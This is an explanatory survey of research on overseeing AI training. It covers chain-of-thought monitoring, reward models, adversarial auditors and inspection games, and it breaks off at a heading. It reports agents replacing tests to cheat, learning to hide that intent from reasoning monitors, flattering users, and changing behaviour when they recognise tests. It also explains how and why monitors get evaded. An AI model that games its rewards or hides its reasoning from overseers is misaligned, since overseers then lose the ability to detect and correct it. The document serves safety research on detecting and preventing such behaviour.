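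*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, calls monitoring an agent's reasoning a "unique opportunity for AI safety", but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is now typical for one advanced agent to review both another's actions and the reasoning it uses to plan them. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

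*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that monitors did better when they read an agent's reasoning than when they read only its actions. The leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which can be just as capable and easier to monitor but uses more computation.

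*Monitoring Monitorability* also tested weak monitors on strong agents. This matters because the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to check it with. The paper reports that giving the weak monitor more computation helped, especially when it could read the agent's reasoning. Monitors also improved when the researchers asked the agent follow-up questions and showed the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies.

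### What a penalty on reasoning teaches

When a monitor can spot a plan to cheat, a developer may want to deduct points for it. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, an agent earned 3.5 points for replacing the tests and about 1.55 on average for an honest attempt. Suppose the agent also wrote out its reasoning, and a monitor deducted 3 points whenever the reasoning mentioned replacing the tests.

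| What the agent does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the problem honestly | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Replaces the tests and mentions it | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Replaces the tests without mentioning it | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Without the penalty, a cheating agent gets the same reward whether or not it mentions the trick. With the penalty, an agent that mentions the trick gets less reward than one that works honestly, as the developer intended. But an agent that cheats without mentioning the trick now gets 3 points more than one that mentions it, and still gets more than an honest agent, so training reinforces silent cheating whenever it occurs.

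In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that their agent learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* replicated the result with Qwen3-4B, the small model that Wong and colleagues used. The agent cheated at close to the maximum rate while the monitor flagged almost none of its reasoning.

The habit also carried over to tasks left out of training, including medical questions that tested for flattery. The agent cheated on these as well, and the monitor again caught almost nothing. A developer who penalises reasoning in one part of training could therefore miss cheating elsewhere. The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs, so the usual effect may be weaker.

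### Penalties on the answer alone

A developer could instead show the monitor only the agent's answers. But *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* found that penalising outputs alone can also make the reasoning less revealing, and that this effect also carries over to other tasks. The penalties on finished programs described earlier could have the same side effect on an agent that writes out its reasoning.

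One likely cause is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to avoid suspicious wording in its answers may also avoid it in its reasoning.

The way training assigns credit is another. The algorithm usually applies one reward to everything the agent wrote, including the reasoning. Suppose an agent that replaces the tests sometimes admits it in a comment in the program, and the output monitor deducts 3 points for such comments. The agent writes one 40% of the time when its reasoning has discussed the trick, and 10% of the time when it hasn't. With these invented figures,

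cheating after open reasoning earns 3.5 − 0.4 × 3 = 2.3

cheating after silent reasoning earns 3.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.2

Training therefore favours silent reasoning, even though the monitor never reads it. The developer could remove this difference by applying the penalty only to the words of the answer, but the shared weights would remain.

### An accidental penalty at Google

In one training run at Google, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this run to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, but they do not describe Argon's own training, because the run was small and was not part of any production model.

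During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was giving up the shortcuts.

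Suppose, for example, that the model produced 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |

By this estimate, silent hacks quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Words that signal hacking fell by 61%, much more than open hacking did, perhaps because the model used fewer of them when it discussed a hack. The estimate is rough because it relies on features associated with hacking rather than a count of hacks.

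The damage was also only partial. A monitor that relied only on the model's admissions could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end, whereas the monitor in the Qwen experiment ended up catching almost nothing. In a comparable Google run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from a single comparison.

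### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

These results support the rule that developers should read the agent's reasoning but never score it. The drawback is that if a monitor finds the agent cheating and the developer does not act on the finding, the agent keeps its reward and training makes the cheating more common.

The developer can, however, use what the monitor finds to repair the task. If the reasoning shows that the agent is replacing the tests, an engineer can make the test file read-only. This stops every hack of that kind, whereas a penalty on reasoning affects only the hacks visible there. At the start of the Google run, roughly nine in ten hacks were visible in the reasoning, so a monitor would probably have found most of the loopholes.

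An engineer can lock a file, but a judge that accepts fluent mistakes or a rubric that rewards length is harder to fix. If the agent uses a loophole without ever mentioning it in its reasoning, the loophole will stay open until someone notices it in the agent's work.

Repairs can also put some pressure on the reasoning if a developer keeps changing the training until the monitor stops raising flags. Judging each repair by a sample of finished solutions avoids this.

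There may also be good reasons to train the reasoning. In *process supervision*, a developer scores a model's reasoning steps as well as its answer. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accepts that this might be the right approach even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor. A model that reasons soundly may need less monitoring, but if its reasoning is no longer readable, the developer has fewer ways to check that it is sound.

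Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose to train the reasoning without a monitor. Their method rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

information = H(output) − H(output, given the reasoning)

H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose an agent cheats on half of its attempts, so a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given attempt is a cheat. If the reasoning settles the question, it supplies the full bit. If it leaves the reader 90% sure, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the reasoning has supplied the other 0.53. Reasoning that looks harmless whether or not the agent cheats supplies no information, so this reward counteracts a monitor's penalty, which encourages the agent to leave cheating out of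 its reasoning.

The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, in one case because the model had been trained against a monitor. In models whose reasoning had not changed this way, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers. High mutual information doesn't guarantee that people can read the reasoning, because a private code would in principle score as well as plain English.

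### What could make reasoning less useful

Even if a developer never penalises a model's reasoning, the model may stop writing it down if it can do the work without doing so, and the developer would lose that evidence. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. It lists more than twenty ways in which current oversight could degrade. For example, models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, and new designs that let a model reason in hidden internal states would severely weaken today's monitoring. Several of these could happen at once, and some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties involved.

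By December the institute had measurements. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a maths problem differs from planning to deceive someone. But a model that can solve such problems without writing out steps could probably also work out a simple way to cheat without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

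In another test, models had to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test measures their ability to omit content, not how often they do so unprompted.

OpenAI's assessment has become less optimistic over the year. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over what they wrote as reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. It also found that better base models and some design changes let models do more without written reasoning. Both abilities are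 imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

The finding about base models is awkward for developers because it concerns ordinary progress. The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text, and *perplexity* measures how well it does so:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the actual next word)

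*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing their reasoning down. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 8, for example, has a perplexity of 8. A developer can avoid penalising reasoning, but is unlikely to give up better prediction.

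Astra's design may also play a part. The model is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each word. Safety researchers said in September that the model reasons less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes.

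According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew about this weakness when the model was released because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

Reasoning can also become hard to read without any attempt to hide it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that three, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. The three had learned to reason in training that rewarded their results, whether or not anyone could follow the steps.

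All these trends are hard to measure precisely. Some tests compare what a model did with what it admits in its reasoning, so researchers must first establish what it did. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that they often rely on rules of thumb that mislabel some cases. If 10 of 100 cases labeled as cheating were honest, a monitor that judged every case correctly would flag only 90 and appear to miss a tenth of the cheating.

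Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have outside evaluators verify how much step-by-step computation each company's models can do that monitors cannot read. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. Evaluators could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, so they would not need to see the models' designs.

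OpenAI already combines several kinds of evidence. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, then uses a model-based reviewer and two stages of automated investigation, and can end with a human response. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute sees no sign of the decline reversing on its own.

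## Retraining the overseer on what the agent produces

When an agent finds a weakness in a fixed overseer, it can exploit that weakness for the rest of training. An obvious remedy is to label the agent's new outputs and retrain the overseer on them. Researchers have studied this kind of joint training since 2014, at first in systems that generate images.

### A generator and a detector

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two models against each other. The *generator* turns random numbers into artificial examples, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The *discriminator*, or detector, receives equal numbers of real and generated examples and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training rewards the detector for accurate estimates and the generator for examples that the detector rates as likely to be real. The paper compares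 the generator to counterfeiters and the detector to the police.

The best possible detector follows a simple formula. Let p_real(x) be the frequency of an example x in the real data and p_generated(x) its frequency among the generated examples. If the detector gives x a probability D of being real, x contributes this much to its score:

p_real(x) × log D + p_generated(x) × log(1 − D)

Raising D improves the first term and worsens the second. The total is highest where the two effects balance, when p_real(x) ÷ D equals p_generated(x) ÷ (1 − D). Solving for D gives

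D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

Suppose sevens make up 10% of the real digits and 2% of the generated ones. The best detector then gives a seven a 10/12, or 83%, chance of being real, so the generator gains by producing more sevens. Once sevens make up 10% of both, that chance falls to 50%. If the two distributions match completely, the best detector gives every example a 50% chance of being real and can only guess.

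Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator reaches this point if both models are flexible enough, the detector becomes optimal after each change to the generator, and those changes are small. In practice, they trained the two models in turn, one step each.

When the detector can only guess, the agent may have become good, or it may only look good. The proof shows that the generator comes to match whatever the developer labelled "real". Matching answers that experts have checked is a good sign. But if the examples are answers that hurried raters liked, the agent may reproduce the raters' mistakes, and the detector will find nothing wrong. A detector will also end up guessing if it is too weak to notice the differences between the agent's answers and the examples.

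Checking correctness separately can reduce this ambiguity. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a detector learns to tell a language model's answers from human ones, but its score affects the reward only if a verifier has already accepted the answer as correct, so a rejected answer gets no reward for sounding human.

### Cycling and learning speeds

Joint training may never settle, as Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) showed in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* with an example in which each model has only one parameter. The real data always equal 0, and the generator always produces the same number, g. The detector gives a number x the suspicion score s × x, where s is a slope that it learns. In the simplest version, with very small training steps, g changes at the rate −s and s changes at the rate g.

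| Point in the cycle | Output g | Slope s | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | The detector learns to suspect positive numbers |
| One quarter | 0 | 1 | The output is perfect, but the detector's slope pushes it below zero |
| Halfway | −1 | 0 | The detector learns to suspect negative numbers |
| Three quarters | 0 | −1 | The output is perfect again, but the slope pushes it above zero |

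The sum g² + s² stays constant, so the two models circle the solution forever. If both update at the same time in larger steps, they spiral outward. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that a newer training objective has the same problem. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spam filter also swung back and forth as spammers adopted and dropped innocent words. In the two-parameter example, adding noise to the data or penalising steep slopes in the detector makes training converge.

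The two models' learning speeds also matter. If the detector learns too slowly, it is almost like a fixed detector, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the generator may then produce nearly the same example every time. If the detector learns much faster than the generator, it may reject everything with near certainty, which gives the generator little information about how to improve. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) recommends making one model, usually the generator, learn slowly enough for the other to settle. But this does not always work, since different speeds did not stop the cycling in the two-parameter example.

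Some systems automatically adjust how often they retrain the overseer. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes an agent that plays chords to accompany a musician. The overseer is a detector that estimates whether chords are real. It trains only when the agent's recent chords have become convincing, roughly when it gives them more than a 63% chance of being real.

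A detector that keeps learning can be much harder to exploit than a frozen one. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model learned to imitate a stronger model's answers. With a frozen detector, the student was reward hacking after about 300 steps, writing answers far longer than the stronger model's. It showed no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps when the detector trained alongside it. The stronger model's answers gave this detector a constant outside standard, but a student that imitates them will also copy their faults.

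### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers of chat models often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score an agent's answers. Training the agent on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *iterated RLHF*, developers collect new human choices between the current agent's answers, retrain the reward model and then train the agent again.

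Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter agent and reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter judge replaced human labellers and also measured true quality. Each round used the judge's choices on 1,000 instructions.

In the first round, agents that moved far from the starting model had true quality below zero. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive at similar distances. The gap between the reward model's scores and true quality also narrowed from round to round, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and a small gap remained. Retraining therefore brought the scores closer to an independent measure in this setting, contrary to the hypothesis of shared blind spots. But the large judge's labels could not be wrong because the judge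 defined true quality, while an agent can mislead human labellers.

Reward models did best when trained on the choices from every round. Training on only the newest choices, or on a fixed-size sample, worked less well. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one.

Retraining the reward model did not always correct an agent that had learned to exploit it. Agents that started each round from the original model were the most reliable. When agents continued from the previous round, their average true quality did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Their answers had become less varied, which left later training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. A developer may therefore need to restore an earlier copy of the agent as well as repair the reward model, even though restoring it loses some of what the agent has learned.

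### Alignment collapse

The agent's outputs in one round become the reward model's training data in the next, so the agent influences the reward model that will score it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats this as a leader-follower game in which the agent moves first and the reward model responds.

Let θ be the agent's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the agent's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let φ\*(θ) be the reward model that results from retraining on the agent's outputs. Over the whole process the agent's objective is J(θ, φ\*(θ)), and a small change in θ affects it in two ways:

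total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ\*/dθ)

The first term, the usual one, measures how the reward changes if the judge stays the same. The second, the *steering term*, measures how the agent's outputs change the judge and how that change affects the agent's reward. Standard training treats the judge as fixed by dropping the steering term, so the agent moves towards whatever the judge currently overrates.

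*Foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO) puts this term back. In a simplified form, it corrects the reward for each answer:

corrected reward = r − γ × (r − U) × s

Here r is the judge's score, U is the answer's true quality, s measures how easily training on the answer would change its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer has a score of 8 but a true quality of 2, an honest one has a score of 5 but a true quality of 6, and γ × s is 0.5 for both. Their corrected rewards are 5 and 5.5, so the honest answer now gets the higher reward.

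The correction assumes that the labels used in retraining are accurate. If the labellers also overrate the flattering answer, the judge's score matches their labels and FPO does not correct it.

Without the steering term, the agent can exploit the judge's errors, and retraining the judge on the resulting outputs can reinforce those errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this *alignment collapse*, and it can happen even when the retraining labels are accurate. Their informal explanation is that the judge may correct its scores for the exploited outputs, but by then the agent has moved on to others that the judge also overrates.

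A judge with too little capacity will always have such errors. Suppose answers are best at 300 words, but the judge can only model quality as a straight-line function of length. Trained on short answers, it learns that longer is better, so the agent starts writing 600 words. The judge is then retrained on only the 600-word answers and learns that shorter is better, so the agent cuts its answers to 50 words. The judge fits the newest data each time, but no straight line can peak at 300. This is closer to the cycling in the two-parameter example than to a blind spot that both systems share.

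The first toy experiment used a judge with this weakness. Each output was a list of 50 numbers. Only three affected quality, which peaked when all three equalled 2. The judge could only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Over 300 rounds of standard training, the agent increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers to raise its score, and true quality fell. With FPO, the agent came close to the best output.

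In the second, the judge was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard agent at first moved towards the best output but then drifted away, while the FPO agent reached it. Using a judge with 256 units in each layer mostly eliminated the collapse without FPO. Retraining on the last 500 examples instead of the last 50 did not reliably help, but retraining on all of them did. In these small systems, a developer could therefore avoid most of the problem by using a larger judge or keeping all the data.

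The correction in the toy experiments depends on U, which a real developer does not know. Gauthier and colleagues therefore added a *lookahead* version that estimates the judge's error from the judge's latest update. If the update lowered an answer's score, the judge had probably been overrating that answer. In a later check, the estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, the agent wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. Only the last layer of the reward model was trained. A frozen copy of the Llama model supplied the preferences for retraining. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the finished agents' answers on 817 questions that test truthfulness.

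| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the frozen model's preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO using the frozen model's preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version that used the frozen model's preferences when choosing answers had the larger gain, but standard training did not have that information at that step. The frozen model also prefers answers to which it assigns high probability, so this correction may have helped partly by keeping the agent close to where it started. The lookahead result is more realistic but weak, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029, or about 0.057 two-sided. These tests also do not account for variation between training runs, and all the runs used the same random seed.

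The theory assumes that the reward model has a unique best setting for any given data. This assumption failed at all 81 points checked in the neural network experiment, although the simplified correction still usually pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula. The theory also assumes that the reward model is trained almost to completion between the agent's updates. In the Llama experiment, both models took one training step every four rounds, so the reward model had little time to settle. Although the theory explains how collapse can happen, the experiments don't show how common it is in large systems.

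### Training a hacker on purpose

A developer can also search for exploits before training the agent that people will use. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a "Hacker" to exploit a fixed reward model and an "Auditor" to recognise the results. Their Auditor works as a monitor. It reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates A, the probability that an answer is genuine. If R is the reward model's score, then

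Hacker's reward = R + 0.5 × log A − penalty for moving away from the starting model

The term log A is zero when the Auditor rates an answer as certainly genuine and falls as that rating drops, so the Hacker learns to get high scores without being detected. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's newest answers and on a store of 1,000 earlier ones that were hard to detect, so that it can still detect old tricks. After a warm-up period, the Auditor trains only while the Hacker is evading detection.

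The researchers then froze the Auditor and trained a new agent on the reward R × A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. If an answer's R is 0.9 and γ is 2, the agent receives 0.71 when A is 0.89 but only 0.04 when A is 0.21.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may simply be good, and an Auditor that learned to flag them would punish good work. Each prompt in the original data comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, which the researchers used to select likely exploits:

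suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C compares directions in the reward model's activations, and equals 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 2, the preferred one 4 and the Hacker's 7, G is 1.5. If C is 0.9, suspicion is only 0.15, and the Hacker's answer is probably very good. If C is 0.2, suspicion is 1.2, and the answer becomes an example of an exploit. For genuine examples, the researchers used preferred answers they had checked against separate measures for each task.

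Training the Auditor on filtered rather than unfiltered answers reduced the share of coding tasks on which agents cheated from 27.9% to 18.4%.

The next table shows the main results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the retraining column, the researchers retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's answers and used no Auditor.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | Original reward model with Auditor |
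|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding tasks with cheating | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding tasks solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining prevented 73% of the increase in flattery and 46% of the increase in cheating on code. The Auditor prevented 93% of the increase in flattery and 73% of the increase in cheating, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

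Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining being a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor checks every answer during training. But the retrained reward model also scores every answer, and both systems are frozen at that stage. A more likely reason is that the Auditor uses information that a single score leaves out. In a test on high-scoring answers, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's averaged 0.89 and 0.21. The comparison also doesn't show how well repeated retraining of the reward model would have worked.

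The Auditor's protection depends on the Hacker finding the right kinds of exploit. Auditors trained on flattery detected padded answers fairly well, and vice versa, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and cheating on code was not much better than guessing, with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. The main results also cover only these three known problems, so they would not reveal a new one.

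### When retraining helps

Retraining needs labels that come from outside the two systems. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses language models that train partly on their own text, and the same arithmetic applies to an overseer that learns partly from its own earlier verdicts. If a share λ of each round's labels comes from the current overseer and the rest are correct, then

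error after t rounds = λᵗ × starting error

If 10% of the labels come from outside, λ is 0.9, and about 35% of the error remains after 10 rounds. Without outside labels, λ is 1 and the error never shrinks. The formula also requires outside labels for every kind of answer, including the exploit. As evidence that outside labels are necessary, Wang and colleagues cite URPO, a training method in which a model's self-generated reward signals often failed to produce a reliable evaluator.

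Keeping old data can help or hurt, depending on who labelled it. In Hardt's model, keeping all of it slows the correction, because most of it repeats the trained model's earlier errors. With the same 10% of outside labels, and a starting set as large as each round's addition, about 81% of the original error would remain after 10 rounds. Wolf et al. and Gauthier et al. found that keeping everything worked best, but all their old labels were accurate. A developer should therefore keep old labels from reliable outside sources and discard the overseer's own old verdicts.

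Retraining the overseer may fail even with suitable labels. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers retrained a reward model on the behaviours that an agent had learned to exploit in counselling and creative writing. The agent still hacked the new reward model, whose accuracy on a standard test rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Adding separate penalties for these behaviours and updating them during training worked better, but this method can respond to an exploit only after it has begun to appear in the agent's answers.

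Answers that predate an exploit are especially useful when labellers choose the better of two answers. Their choice reveals how they judge the exploit only if one answer uses it and the other does not. If a share p of the agent's answers use the exploit, then 2p(1 − p) of random pairs will differ in this way, which is 50% when half of the answers use it but only about 2% when 99% do. In the latter case, if the developer pairs each new answer with one written before the exploit appeared, 99% of the pairs will differ.

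## A solver and an auditor trained together

Retraining can keep an overseer accurate, but even an accurate overseer catches errors only in the work it checks. Each check uses computation, and an overseer that learns from rewards may check less once it rarely finds errors. Agarwal and colleagues studied this problem by training two language models together. The *solver*, which is the agent, writes programs, and the auditor either challenges a program or lets it pass. Their analysis starts from the economics of crime, which has long studied people who may break a rule and officials who may or may not check.

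### Deterrence and the inspection game

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, proposed that a person commits an offence when it brings more expected benefit than other uses of the same time and resources. If an offence brings a gain g, and the offender faces a punishment p with probability c, then

expected gain from offending = g − c × p

A higher chance of getting caught or a heavier punishment can deter the offence, as in the model of audited loan applications. Catching more offenders costs money, so Becker asked how much a society should spend on enforcement and how many offences it should therefore tolerate.

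Becker treated the chance of getting caught as something the authority sets through its spending. In an *inspection game*, that chance depends on an inspector who also responds to incentives. If everyone complies, inspectors gain nothing from inspecting and stop. Once nobody inspects, people gain by cheating and start to cheat, so neither situation lasts. The only stable outcome, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, is a *mixed equilibrium*, where people cheat and inspectors inspect, each with a certain probability.

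### The mixed equilibrium

Agarwal and colleagues apply this game to a solver and an auditor. They call a good answer "aligned", and in this model an audit is a challenge that always reveals whether the answer is good. The equilibrium depends on these quantities:

- Ω (omega) is what the solver gains from a bad answer before any penalty. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback can make persuasive but wrong answers rewarding in this way.
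- r_A is the solver's reward when an answer passes an audit or nobody audits it.
- r_M is the lower reward when an audit exposes a bad answer.
- r_catch is the auditor's reward for exposing a bad answer.
- r_fp is the auditor's penalty for challenging a good one.
- r_audit is the cost of any audit.

An aligned answer earns the solver r_A. A bad answer earns r_A + Ω, minus the reward gap r_A − r_M if the auditor challenges it. The two are equally attractive when

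P(audit) = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The auditor earns nothing by letting an answer pass. By challenging it, the auditor earns on average

(1 − P(aligned)) × r_catch − P(aligned) × r_fp − r_audit

This is zero when

P(aligned) = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

The solver's rewards therefore determine how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver behaves well. The next table changes one value at a time from a baseline of r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2, r_fp = 0.6, Ω = 0.3 and a reward gap of 1.

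| Rewards | Aligned answers | Answers audited | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Reward gap doubled to 2 | 50% | 15% | 42.5% |
| r_catch doubled to 2 | 69% | 30% | 21.5% |

Doubling the solver's penalty makes the outcome worse. The penalty works at first. With 30% of answers still audited, a bad answer gains 0.3 and loses 0.6 on average, so the solver gives more aligned answers. The auditor then finds too few bad answers to make auditing worthwhile, and it audits less until the solver gains from bad answers again. The share of aligned answers returns to 50%, but the auditor now misses more of the bad ones. Increasing the auditor's reward for each catch does improve the solver's behaviour, because the auditor then keeps checking when bad answers are rarer.

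Social scientists call the first effect the *paradox of penalties*, and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim the formula as new. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, analysed crime as a game between criminals and the police, and found that penalties change what the police do but not how much crime there is. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, found the same with two more elaborate models. But the result depends on the details of the game. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises Tsebelis's game using findings from mostly British criminal justice studies, and concludes that the severity of penalties may affect offending, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law.

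Suppose the judge that settles each challenge makes mistakes, condemning 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. With the starting rewards, the auditor must now challenge 43% of answers to deter the solver, and the share of aligned answers falls to 43%.

In this version of the model, the auditor earns r_catch whenever the judge condemns an answer, even wrongly. If r_catch exceeds 7.4, the auditor gains by challenging every answer even when all of them are good, because its rewards from occasional wrongful verdicts outweigh what it loses by challenging. The solver then always behaves well and the auditor always checks. Agarwal and colleagues still consider this outcome undesirable because it requires so many audits. The judge would also condemn a tenth of the good answers.

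### What people do in inspection games

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox on 196 people in a Leipzig laboratory. Half of them could steal from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector. A theft gained the thief 5 points and lost the victim 10. Inspectors gave up 5 points to inspect and earned 10 for catching a thief. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the other half.

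With r_fp at zero, the formulas above predict that people will steal half the time under both punishments, and that inspectors will check 83% of the time when punishment is light and 20% when it is heavy. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

| Rounds | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light punishment, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
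| Heavy punishment, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Heavy punishment, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Light punishment, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Heavier punishment reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but by much less than expected. It also reduced theft, contrary to the theory, and this effect was larger. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same two effects and adds that people learn slowly in such games. That paper also has 196 participants, so it probably describes the same sessions and should not count as separate evidence.

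The theory also predicts that higher rewards for inspectors reduce crime without increasing inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this on another 200 people. Theft fell as predicted, but inspections rose. So people responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory requires, but also to their own.

The effect of fines and bonuses also depends on who receives the fines and who pays the bonuses. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) describes an inspection game in which standard theory predicts that fines deter violations, while bonuses for compliance encourage violations. That would follow if the inspector keeps the fines and pays the bonuses. A fine then adds to the inspector's reward for a catch, like r_catch, while a bonus makes it more expensive to inspect someone who has complied, like r_fp. In the experiment, fines did deter violations.

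Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) studied employers who inspect workers. When employers could reward or punish only after an inspection, both methods reduced shirking equally well. When they could do so without inspecting, rewards worked better. Employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards.

These experiments give stronger support to the advice to reward inspectors for catches than to the claim that penalties are useless. They don't show whether language models behave like the human subjects or as the theory predicts. Agarwal and colleagues cite the human results as a reason to measure what trained models do instead of trusting the equilibrium formula.

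### Why two learning systems may not settle

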